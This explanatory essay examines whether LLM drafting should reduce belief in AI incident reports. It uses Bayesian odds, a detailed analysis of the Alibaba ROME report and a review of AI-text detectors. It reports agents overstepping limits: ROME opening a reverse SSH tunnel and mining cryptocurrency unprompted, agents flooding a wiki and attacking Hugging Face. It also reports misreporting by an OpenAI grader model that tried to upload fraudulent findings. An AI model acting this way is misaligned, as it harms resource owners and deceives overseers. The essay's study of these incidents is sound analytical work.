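# AI-assisted writing and the credibility of AI safety findings and incident reports

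## Incident reports, language models and grounds for belief

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. AI developers, safety researchers, customers and journalists write these reports, and regulators and legislators rely on them when deciding what to do about the technology. Many of the writers now use a language model (LLM), an AI system such as Claude, GPT or Qwen that produces text, for part of the work. Readers have noticed, and some discount any account of AI misbehaviour whose prose looks machine-written.

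That reaction confuses the question of who wrote the report with the question of whether the event happened as described. An engineer who lost a database to an AI system may ask another AI system to write the account, and a hoaxer can type a false one by hand. Authorship may still be some evidence of whether a report is true, and how much can be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic once the terms are clear.

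### What the reports are and who writes them

The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is only a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes near misses. If an AI system tries to wipe a server but fails because it lacks a password, that is an incident under the broader definition but a hazard under the OECD's. The broader definition suits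 AI safety better because many of the field's most discussed events did little or no damage.

Most of the disputed cases involve an agent, meaning a language model set up to act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Agents leave logs, which are machine-made records of what a system did and when. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of events within an organisation's systems and networks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an agent's log should hold: the instructions it received, the web pages and other outside material it took in, its reasoning text, its actions, and the times of all these.

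A red-team write-up is a report by people who deliberately tested a system for failures or weaknesses. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* adds that the testers often work in a controlled environment and with the developer. Because they caused the failure on purpose, they should be able to explain how to reproduce it, but whether they do varies a good deal. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field without consensus on how to scope, structure or assess such tests, and *Organization Matters* (2025) repeats the complaint that the field lacks clear reporting standards.

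AI incident reports come from the laboratories themselves, testers, users, firms that build products on someone else's model, and outsiders who discover incidents by chance. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a public page (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The evaluation group METR lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*: 18 from its own tests, 24 from public documents (nearly all of them from Anthropic) and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a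 wiki*).

Some recipients of incident reports have legal powers. Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to the article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In California, both developers and members of the public can file reports with the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent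 death or serious injury. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Legislators also act without any formal reporting channel. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two members of Congress wrote to ask the company about similar cases, and one of them promised hearings if his party won the House, Fortune (2026) reported.

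California's reporting form must cover four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it arose from internal use of the model. A developer could have a language model draft that statement, attach no logs, and still comply in full.

### What a model can do to a report

"Written with AI" covers several practices, and they differ in how much the human author knew before the model started.

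Translation begins from a text in which the author has already said everything. The danger is that the translator drops a hedge, so that "the agent appears to have deleted the files" becomes "the agent deleted the files". Anyone who reads both languages can catch this error.

Copy-editing also begins from a finished text, but it is riskier than it looks. The moderators of LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears, warn in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that a model's edits often introduce rephrasings, extra qualifiers and swapped vocabulary that change what a passage means. They add that authors miss these changes because it is easy to skim over the model's style. In an incident report, the whole dispute may be over one such word, such as "unauthorised" or "attempted". Cleaning up dictation is similar to copy-editing. In the comments on the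 same announcement, Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, described dictating a verbatim draft, giving the audio to Google's model Gemini with samples of his past writing, and then editing the result.

Drafting from notes leaves more to the model. The author supplies fragments, such as the times of some events, an error message and a complaint, and the model writes the sentences that connect them. Connecting the fragments this way adds claims. For example, "The agent ignored the warning and then deleted the volume" asserts an order of events and something close to a motive, and the notes may contain neither.

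A model may summarise logs or other documents whose content no person knew beforehand. METR had an LLM agent search public documents for incidents, and a Claude model scored each one's severity within tiers that METR had defined. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news media. Its summary of the wiki affair in *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is tagged "AI generated" and puts the number of messages above 18,000, while SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts. The two figures may count different things. A count of the wiki's own pages would help a reader choose between them, but the tag does not.

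Finally, a person can ask a model for a convincing account of something that never happened, and a model can also produce one without being asked. Forlini describes a case from 6 October 2026 in which an OpenAI model that the company used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

A text is LLM-drafted if its wording came mainly from a language model, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. The term covers both an honest engineer's write-up from notes and a complete fabrication, and readers can seldom tell them apart by the prose alone.

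### Testimony and evidence that others can check

A reader who did not witness an incident can believe a report of it on either of two grounds. One is testimony, where a person vouches for the statement and can be questioned about it. The other is evidence that people besides the author can examine.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay that LessWrong's moderators later drew on for their rules, gives the fullest account of why AI drafting damages testimony. It starts from the premise that people have to defer to each other because most of what they are told is hard to verify independently. They can do so safely only because speakers stake some reputation on what they assert, and others keep track of how often each speaker is right, and about what. Listeners can also ask what a word meant or what the speaker is least sure of. If three people repeat a story, listeners can trace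 it back and discover that all three heard it from the same witness. A sentence from a model breaks this arrangement because there may be nobody who held the belief it expresses. If the person who published it is asked why they were so confident, they may reread it and find that they are not.

The essay argues that readers want to know what process produced a text and to be able to go back to its source with questions. This is its answer to the objection that two identical texts must be worth the same to the reader, whoever or whatever produced them. The answer seems right for incident reports, where the follow-up question ("did you see the deletion yourself, or infer it?") often matters more than the first account.

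The argument is weaker against mixed authorship, and the essay concedes that the objection applies less the more a person changes the model's text. Nanda proposed that authors could declare that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves, and said that he cuts anything from the model that he considers false testimony. If an author checks every line in this way and answers questions afterwards, nothing seems to be missing from the testimony. But readers may not be able to tell whether an author has done so, because careful and careless authors can publish very similar prose. The forum's moderators also doubted that most writers judge their own case correctly. AI drafting therefore weakens testimony mainly by leaving readers unsure how much of the text anyone is vouching for.

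Checkable evidence does not depend on anyone's sincerity. In the DSEwiki case, four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Even if a language model had written their whole report, the edit history would have been the same, and a sceptic could have checked it. This is corroboration, meaning support for a report from a source its author does not control.

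A log that the author pastes into the report does not corroborate it, since a model can produce plausible log lines as easily as plausible paragraphs. The log becomes corroboration when it comes from another source, such as the hosting company, the owner of the affected site or a public archive. Even a genuine log is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Ezell and colleagues caution that the reasoning text an agent writes does not always match the process that led to its action.

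Logs also expire, and outsiders rarely see them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer where it found violations of its usage policies. In October, OpenAI disclosed incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. A user who noticed an incident that late might have no logs left to cite. Public incident databases draw on news stories and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found that these databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the agent's tools. The incident reports California receives are exempt from the state's public records law. For many incidents, then, the public has little more than testimony, and in those cases suspicion of AI authorship can influence belief the most.

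### How far suspicion should move a reader

The rule for revising a belief in the light of a new sign is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

*odds that the report is false, after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears when a claim is false than when it is true. Here the sign is LLM drafting, so the ratio is the share of false reports that are LLM-drafted divided by the share of true reports that are.

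In an invented example, 60% of false incident reports and 40% of true ones are LLM-drafted, a ratio of 1.5. A reader who starts with even odds that a report is false should move from 1:1 to 1.5:1 on learning that it is LLM-drafted, which is a 60% chance that it is false. Equivalently, out of 100 false and 100 true reports, 60 false and 40 true ones are LLM-drafted, so 60 of the 100 LLM-drafted reports are false.

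The starting point matters as much as the sign. If only one report in ten from some channel is false, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the same ratio takes them to 1.5 to 9, and the chance of falsehood rises from 10% to about 14%. A reader who throws the report away at that point, without checking its claims, commits what may be called heuristic dismissal, and in this channel would be discarding six true reports for every false one. (Someone with a hundred reports and time to check ten may still use the sign to decide where to begin. That is a decision about effort, and it leaves the odds where they were.)

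The ratio also depends on who has taken up the tools. If hardly any honest reporters used language models, say 5% against the same 60% of false reports, it would be 12, and an even prior would jump to 92%. Suspicion would then be well founded. As honest reporters adopt the tools, the figure sinks:

| False reports that are LLM-drafted | True reports that are LLM-drafted | Likelihood ratio | Chance of falsehood, from an even prior |
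|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

When everyone drafts with a model, evidence of LLM drafting appears in every report and doesn't help readers tell true reports from false ones. Even before then, its value is limited. At most 100% of false reports can be LLM-drafted, so once 70% of true reports are, the ratio of the two shares cannot exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. As LLM use spreads, evidence that a person wrote a report can become a stronger sign of truth for a while. In the row with 95% and 90%, people wrote 5% of the false reports and 10% of the true ones mainly in their own words, so learning that a report was written this way halves the odds that it is false, though few reports would qualify.

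All of this assumes that the reader knows the report is LLM-drafted. Usually the reader only suspects it, and because people and detection software both make mistakes, a suspicion will generally have a ratio closer to 1 than the fact would. The shares are also hard to estimate, because that would require a large set of reports independently confirmed as true or false, with an honest record of how each was written.

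Evidence from outside the report follows the same rule and often shifts the odds much more. In the invented example, with the even prior, suppose the owner of the affected system finds a matching log entry for 80% of true reports and 4% of false ones. A match then multiplies the odds of falsehood by 4/80, or 0.05. If drafting habits don't affect whether a match turns up, the reader can multiply the two ratios, and 1.5 × 0.05 gives odds of 0.075 to 1, or about a 7% chance that the report is false. If the reader knew nothing about who wrote it, the chance would be about 5%.

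## The Alibaba ROME report of an agent mining cryptocurrency

A research team at Alibaba reported that an AI agent began mining cryptocurrency on the company's servers without anyone asking it to. In March 2026, readers had to judge the report without an outside log to check it against. A detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, then flagged the story as AI-written.

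### The incident and its retelling

The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) dates the team's paper to December 2025, with a revision the following January. Most of the paper, whose lead author is Weixun Wang, is about software for training agents. The team used that software to build ROME, an open-source model with 30 billion parameters that does long coding tasks by typing commands and running programs. The researchers report the incident in section 3.1.4, where they explain why they added safety examples to their training data.

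The researchers wrote that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfigured setting or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times across several runs. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their records of the agent's activity and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the traffic.

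The ROME report describes two acts in particular. In the first, the agent opened a "reverse SSH tunnel" to a computer outside Alibaba. SSH is a standard way to control a machine remotely. Firewalls usually block strangers from connecting inward, but in a reverse tunnel the protected machine opens the connection, and whoever is at the other end can send commands back through it. In the second, the agent used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either. The team attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning (RL), a training method in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They called it "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization".

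For two months the passage drew little attention. A forum commenter later said that it was an anecdote in the safety section of a capabilities paper, and that most readers skim such sections. Then Alexander Long, who runs the AI research firm Pluralis, posted the passage on X and called it an "insane sequence of statements". Axios then published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* on 7 March, and The Block published an article the next day. Neither outlet got an immediate reply from the team or from Alibaba.

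The researchers gave no reason for the mining beyond their phrase about side effects, but the retellings added a motive. According to The Block, the agent had "apparently decided on its own" that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* made much the same claim. One commenter asked the poster whether the motive was an inference, and another voted the post down for calling the incident "confirmed". Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that AI systems with very different aims will all find certain actions useful, such as gathering resources. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) repeats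 the incident as fact.

### Doubts about the prose

On 7 March, Max Spero of Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, reported on X that he had run the paper through it. The detector scored most parts as human-written but the story of the rogue agent as AI-written. A reader cited the result in the comments on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* as another reason for scepticism.

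The replies there mostly debated whether detectors work. One commenter said they just count stock phrases, and showed that Pangram had flagged a paragraph the commenter had typed by hand. A second commenter, who said that LessWrong itself relies on Pangram, replied that the mistake proved little because the paragraph opened with "As an AI language model". The second commenter also said that the incident passage had seemed machine-written to them before they heard of Spero's test. That is a second opinion, but not a fully independent one, since a practised reader and a detector may be reacting to the same phrasing.

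If Pangram was right and a model wrote the passage, the team may have invented the incident. It is also possible that the incident was real but the account became more dramatic or more certain in the drafting, or that the model described it accurately, perhaps from notes in Chinese. The detector's result cannot distinguish an embellished account from an accurate one, because a model would have written the passage in either case.

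The result is evidence of invention only if a team making up an incident is more likely to use a model to write the account than a team reporting a real one. That may be so, since a team inventing an incident has no notes to work from. The contrast with the rest of the paper also needs explaining, because it suggests the team did not simply draft everything with a model. But the passage is a story in a paper that otherwise consists of definitions, formulas and lists of methods, and researchers who are comfortable writing technical English may still want help with a story. If 80% of teams inventing an incident and 50% of teams reporting a real one would use a model for such a passage (both figures are made up), the likelihood ratio is 1.6. A reader who began with a 10% suspicion of invention should end at about 15%.

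### Doubts about the content

Other objections apply whether or not AI helped write the report. One concerns which model was responsible. A LessWrong commenter noticed that the team blames RL but describes the incident in the section on data preparation, which covers work done before RL. The passage says the events occurred "when rolling out the instances for the trajectory". In the paper, an instance is a packaged task with its own software environment and tests, and a trajectory is the record of an agent attempting one. The team collected many trajectories by having existing models attempt tasks, so that ROME could learn from the records. These teacher models included Claude and a large Qwen coding model. If the incident happened at this stage, one of the teacher models may have been responsible, and RL on ROME could not have caused it.

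Other details support the team's version. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with "RL traces", which they would have only if some RL was under way. Papers are also organized more by topic than by date. An incident in an early RL run could have led the team to make safety data for a later one, and the data section would then be a natural place to describe it. But the passage refers only to "the agent". Press reports inferred that this was ROME, a reasonable inference because the paper was about ROME.

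The word "instrumental" is harder to interpret. An instrumental act is a means to an end and a side effect is unintended, so "instrumental side effects" is nearly a contradiction. The phrase might mean only that the mining was a by-product of using tools. It might also refer to the theory that Semafor mentioned, in which case the team was making a much larger claim. One commenter asked Claude Opus 4.6 to interpret the phrase, and it gave both meanings and suggested that the wording was "a deliberate choice" to hint at the theory without committing to it. If a language model also wrote the phrase, there may have been no such choice. AI drafting does matter here, because readers can settle the meaning only by asking the person who intended it, and there may be no such person.

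The story also becomes more certain as it goes on. In the first paragraph, the firewall flags traffic "consistent with cryptomining-related activity". In the second, the team has "observed" the agent using processors for mining, "quietly diverting compute away from training" and raising costs. In between, the researchers say that the agent's logs showed it starting the relevant steps, but they don't identify a mining program or a wallet, or say how much processor time was lost. A model combining notes can easily turn a suspicion into an observation in this way, and so can a person who wants to tell a good story.

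The researchers evidently had the records to settle such questions. They mention firewall alerts, system telemetry, RL traces and the model's own logs, and say they pooled the logs for a statistical analysis. Section 3.1.4 reproduces none of these records and gives no task prompt, date or count of the episodes that went wrong. It presents the analysis only as three categories of problem: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. ROME is public, but good behaviour from the released model would reveal little about the earlier agent, because the team went on to make examples of safe behaviour for later training.

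A rival explanation is that the traffic was real but the agent had no part in planning it. In *sfv's shortform*, another LessWrong thread, a reader replying to sfv suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. The reader argued that a reverse tunnel is nearly useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker who wants to look around and find somewhere to mine.

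A poisoned package fits the team's evidence better than it may seem to. Installing a package involves running code, so it would produce the same timing match that persuaded the researchers. The logs might also look the same, since an agent that installs a poisoned package has started a step that led to the traffic. The repeated alerts would make sense if the package belonged to a task that came up in several runs. However, the team had considered an outside attack from the start and moved away from that explanation after reading the logs. In the other thread, one commenter could not believe that competent researchers would miss an employee's mining code or a planted instruction to the agent, but another replied that they could "absolutely" imagine it.

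### The explanation from FutureLab2025

On 8 March an account called FutureLab2025 posted an explanation on X, which is quoted under *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*. According to the post, a model was assigned a security audit in which it had to investigate abnormal CPU usage on a server. It then "went off-script" and staged a suspicious scene on the server by simulating a program that mines cryptocurrency.

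The commenter who shared this post called it a follow-up from Alibaba. The evidence for that is good but indirect. ROLL is part of the training software in the ROME paper, and its project page, Alibaba's *ROLL*, credits it to Taotian Future Living Lab and Alibaba AI Engine Team. The team's site, Alibaba's *Elite RL Research Team*, gives nearly the same names and lists ROME among its work. "FutureLab" is an obvious short form of Future Living Lab. The account therefore probably belongs to people who worked on the paper, but a matching name is weaker evidence than confirmation from the company. Even if the account is genuine, a lab's post on X is not an official finding by Alibaba.

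If the post is genuine, it changes the story a good deal. Hidden miners are a common reason for a server to be mysteriously busy, so a model asked to investigate such a server might well think of one. If it found no cause, it might start a miner itself. That would be odd and unwelcome behaviour, but very different from seeking money.

| What the team reported in the paper | What the quoted post adds | Effect on the claim |
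|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked the agent to mine | The model "went off-script" | Supports it, although the task already concerned suspicious activity |
| The agent mined cryptocurrency | The model simulated a miner | Weakens it |
| Mining took graphics processors away from training and raised costs | Only CPU usage comes up, as the subject of the audit | Leaves it unexplained |
| The agent opened a tunnel to an outside computer | Nothing | Leaves it unexplained |
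| Alerts recurred across several runs | One model on one task | Could fit, if the same task came up repeatedly |
| RL produced the behaviour | Nothing | Leaves it unexplained |

The accuracy of the paper's description depends largely on what "simulate" means. A dummy program that only keeps a processor busy would not send mining traffic through a firewall, but a real mining program started for show would, and it would also use real computing power. In that case, the paper would be roughly right about the act, but the press reports would be wrong about the motive.

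The tunnel, which the researchers called the "most striking instance" of the agent's behaviour, is harder to explain, because an agent only pretending to mine would not need one. The model may have added the tunnel to make its scene more convincing, or the tunnel may have come from a separate episode. The quoted sentences do not support one guess over the other.

They also leave open which model was involved. A reply to the commenter who had raised the problem of the data section suggested that a teacher model had been simulating an attack for a student model to investigate. This would fit the passage's place in the paper. It would also resemble the system the researchers say they built after the incident to plant security problems in otherwise ordinary tasks. If the miner came out of that kind of work, the paper reverses cause and response. But the post as quoted mentions no student, and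 "went off-script" suggests that nobody had asked for a simulated attack.

The post puts the words "construct a suspicious process scenario" in quotation marks, as though the writer copied them from the model's reasoning or output. If so, somebody had gone back to the logs, which counts a little in the post's favour. Publishing the surrounding lines would have answered most of the questions in the table.

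### Two bets with different rules

Some readers pointed to Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, as a measure of how believable the incident was. The LessWrong thread discusses two markets, whose prices are hard to compare because their rules differ. One resolves YES unless significant evidence appears before 2028 that the AI was not responsible. Confirmation from a trusted third party would also resolve it YES. A commenter who disliked this rule opened another market that resolves YES only if significant evidence emerges to support the story.

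Suppose traders think the story is 60% likely to be true, and that there is a 10% chance of decisive evidence appearing in time, whether the story is true or false. The market that defaults to YES resolves NO only if the story is false and someone shows it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. The market that requires evidence for YES resolves YES only if the story is true and someone shows it, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. Traders with the same belief should therefore price the first market at about 96% and the second at about 6%.

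If they then halved their confidence in the story to 30%, the first price would fall only to 93% and the second to 3%. When decisive evidence is unlikely, both prices mostly reflect the expectation that none will appear, so a high price in the default-YES market doesn't show that traders believe the researchers.

One commenter described Manifold at the time as "a little skeptical". The market resolves in the report's favour if no damaging evidence emerges, so even mild scepticism would mean that traders expected such evidence or had not read the rules. As of December 2026, the deadline is still more than a year away.

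The reasons offered for a NO were that an outside hacker had given the agent hidden instructions, that an employee had used the model to mine, or that the researchers had lied. Another commenter complained that no answer covered an agent that mined unprompted but for no instrumental reason, perhaps because cryptocurrency "sounds neat". The explanation from FutureLab2025 is close to that missing answer. In it, an AI did act without instructions, as the YES side held, but it did so to stage a scene for an audit. Someone would have to decide whether this is evidence for or against the story, and the creator of the default-YES market promised only to use "best judgment" in ambiguous cases.

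### Which reading fits best

It seems unlikely that the researchers invented the incident. They admitted to a security failure on their employer's machines and to "clear legal and reputational exposure", and readers in sfv's thread noted that China heavily restricts cryptocurrency mining. The researchers also put the account in the middle of a long technical paper, and one LessWrong commenter argued that liars would probably have made more of it. The team did have some incentives to invent it, since the incident makes a vivid case for their safety data and shows Alibaba Cloud's firewall catching something. A team that regretted an invention might also retreat to a milder version like the one on X, but it would more naturally choose a version that dealt with the tunnel.

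It is also hard to accept the passage as an accurate account that happens to be in AI-written prose. For that to be true, the explanation on X would have to be mistaken, come from an impostor, or cover only one of several episodes. The last is quite possible, since the researchers wrote of repeated violations. Even so, they never say which model acted or what "instrumental" means, and they describe the mining first as suspected and then as observed without explaining the change.

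Exaggeration of a real event explains more of the evidence. An agent probably did set off the firewall by running something it had not been told to run, and the team probably described this with more drama and certainty than its records justified. A language model may have added some of that drama and certainty, but the case for this explanation rests on the content of the passage and the later post on X, and would be nearly as strong without Pangram's result. The claim that alarmed people most, that an AI sought money and computing power to further its goals, has the weakest support. The researchers never clearly made it, and the post suggests a different motive.

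The most useful missing records are the agent's sequence of commands in the tunnel episode and the task prompt. They would show whether the agent wrote the tunnel command itself or installed software that did. Alibaba Cloud could also release the firewall's entry for the same minutes, with the outside address masked, to help confirm the timing. This would be only partial corroboration, because the firewall and the research team belong to the same corporate group.

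## What AI-text detectors can and cannot show

Pangram, which flagged the ROME passage, is one of several commercial detectors. Older detectors got a bad reputation, partly for flagging text written entirely by humans, and some of the scepticism about the ROME flag was based on that history. The best current detectors work differently and rarely make that mistake. They still miss a good deal of LLM text, and their scores for edited or translated writing are hard to interpret.

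### How a text gets its score

Older detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, so software can run a finished text through a model and look up the probability of every word the author chose. The usual summary is perplexity:

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on through n words. If the words of a four-word sentence had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product would be 1/64 and the perplexity about 2.8, roughly as if each word were one of three equally likely choices. Models tend to pick likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Many of these detectors also measure "burstiness", or how much the predictability of the words varies over the text.

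People can write predictable text too. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, note that perplexity methods fail on the Declaration of Independence because language models have seen it in training. Routine technical prose poses a similar problem, since a sentence like "The on-call engineer restarted the service at 14:05" is predictable whether a person or a model wrote it.

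Pangram is a neural network classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Emi and Spero, who work at the company, started with about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021. They then had language models write "synthetic mirrors", which match particular human documents in topic and length. *DAMAGE* (2025), a Pangram study of tools that disguise AI text, gives examples of the prompts. For a customer review, the prompt asks for a review of the same business with the same star rating and length. For a student essay, the model first suggests a title for the original, then writes a new essay to fit that title. Because each pair shares a topic and length, the network has to learn differences in the writing.

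Mirroring all 28 million documents would have cost too much, and most pairs were easy to tell apart. The developers therefore trained the network on a smaller set and ran it over more of the human documents. They added the ones it wrongly flagged as AI-written, along with their mirrors, to the training set and trained it again. The company credits this step, called "hard negative mining", for the detector's low false positive rate.

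Pangram's software cuts a submitted text into segments, scores each one with a neural network, and combines the scores into an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Since version 3, the network has also estimated how heavily an AI model edited the text. Pangram trained it to do this by applying 303 editing instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive", to human texts and labelling each result with the amount of editing. In one recent version, a score up to 0.25 means human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately assisted, and anything higher AI (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, *Pangram 3.3*, 2026). The developers could label the training examples because they had the originals. For an incident report, there is usually no original to compare, and the score is an estimate from style alone.

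### False positives

Several groups have run Pangram on text that almost certainly came from people, in most cases because it predates ChatGPT. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) used newspaper and magazine articles. Epoch AI, a research institute, used passages from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used scientific abstracts, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used older web pages as a control. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used the largest mixture, which combined peer reviews,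 student essays, news, fiction and other public collections.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram's wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0, at a score cutoff of 0.5 |
| Russell and colleagues | 150 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 2 |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 |

The company reports an error rate of 0.0041% for version 4, or about one text in 24,000 (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*). The outside tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. For example, finding no errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. But the larger samples suggest a rate well below one in a thousand for ordinary English prose.

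Detectors vary a lot in how often they mistake human writing for AI text. In Epoch AI's test, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged no human texts as AI, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. An older free detector that Jabarian and Imas tried flagged about 95% of human passages at a cutoff of 0.5. A claim that AI detectors are reliable or unreliable therefore means little without the product's name and version.

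Nearly all of these tests use old human text, which Pangram was also trained on, so some of the documents may be the same. Testing on recent writing would avoid this overlap, but nobody can be sure whether a human wrote it. Desai and colleagues had this problem with news articles published after the models' release. Newer models may have written some of the apparent false positives.

A detector's false positive rate can also depend on which labels count as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) compares detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero both had very low false positive rates for the label "AI", but Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI. A reader who accuses a writer because of a "mixed" label is relying on a weaker test than the published error rates suggest.

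The most famous criticism of detectors is that they are biased against non-native English speakers. Liang and colleagues found this bias consistently in 2023 when they ran 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, through commercial detectors. Emi and Spero, who describe the study, suggest that the essays' simple language may have caused the bias, which is consistent with how perplexity-based detectors work. They kept the essays out of Pangram's training data, and Pangram falsely flagged none of them, while GPTZero's updated model flagged 7.7%. In larger collections, Pangram flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia.

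Those are the company's numbers, but there is some outside evidence. A contributor to the *Pan African Review* argued that detectors penalise the careful English of African writers. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports that the blogger Cremieux then tested 150 of the journal's articles from before 2024, and Pangram flagged none of them.

Non-native writers may still be at a disadvantage because some of them use AI to translate or polish their own text. *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, notes that this makes a flag more likely. Such flags are often correct, since a model did supply the wording, but they would also fall on an engineer who saw an incident, wrote it up in Chinese and used a model to translate it into English.

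The false positive rate for incident reports is unknown, because none of the tests above used a collection of them. It could well be higher than the table suggests. A typical incident report has a timeline, a list of fixes and perhaps a standard form, and Masrour and colleagues warn that lists, instructions, technical manuals and templated text are more prone to false positives. However, Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.01% of 11,652 documents from Amazon's cloud manuals.

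### Missed text

Detectors miss LLM text far more often than they flag human text, and the rate depends heavily on what the author asked the model to do. Epoch AI gave three leading models short prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and Pangram caught all 297 results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) had the same success with 200 AI texts. Epoch AI also showed each model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in that style. Pangram then missed 10% overall and 25% of the scientific writing, including 16 of the 33 scientific passages from Google's Gemini. GPTZero did about as badly. (Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Otherwise Pangram's overall figure would have been 6%.)

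Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment comes closer to how an engineer might draft a report from notes. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce published abstracts to key points and then expand the points into new abstracts. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, compared with 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The share it missed also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

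Muse-Glimmer came out in August 2026 and the tested version of Pangram dates from May, so the company cannot have trained it on that model's output. Such training can make a large difference. One of the researchers' own detectors, trained on Meta's earlier models, caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while another, trained on Muse-Glimmer itself, caught 97.4%. The worst failures came when a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. But Pangram's misses had no clear relation to release date across the 23 versions, so age doesn't explain everything. Pangram has since retired the version they tested. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, which is probably an easier task than catching rewrites of human abstracts.

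AI text is harder to detect in languages other than English. In the benchmark that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used, Pangram 4 detected about 71% of the non-English AI text.

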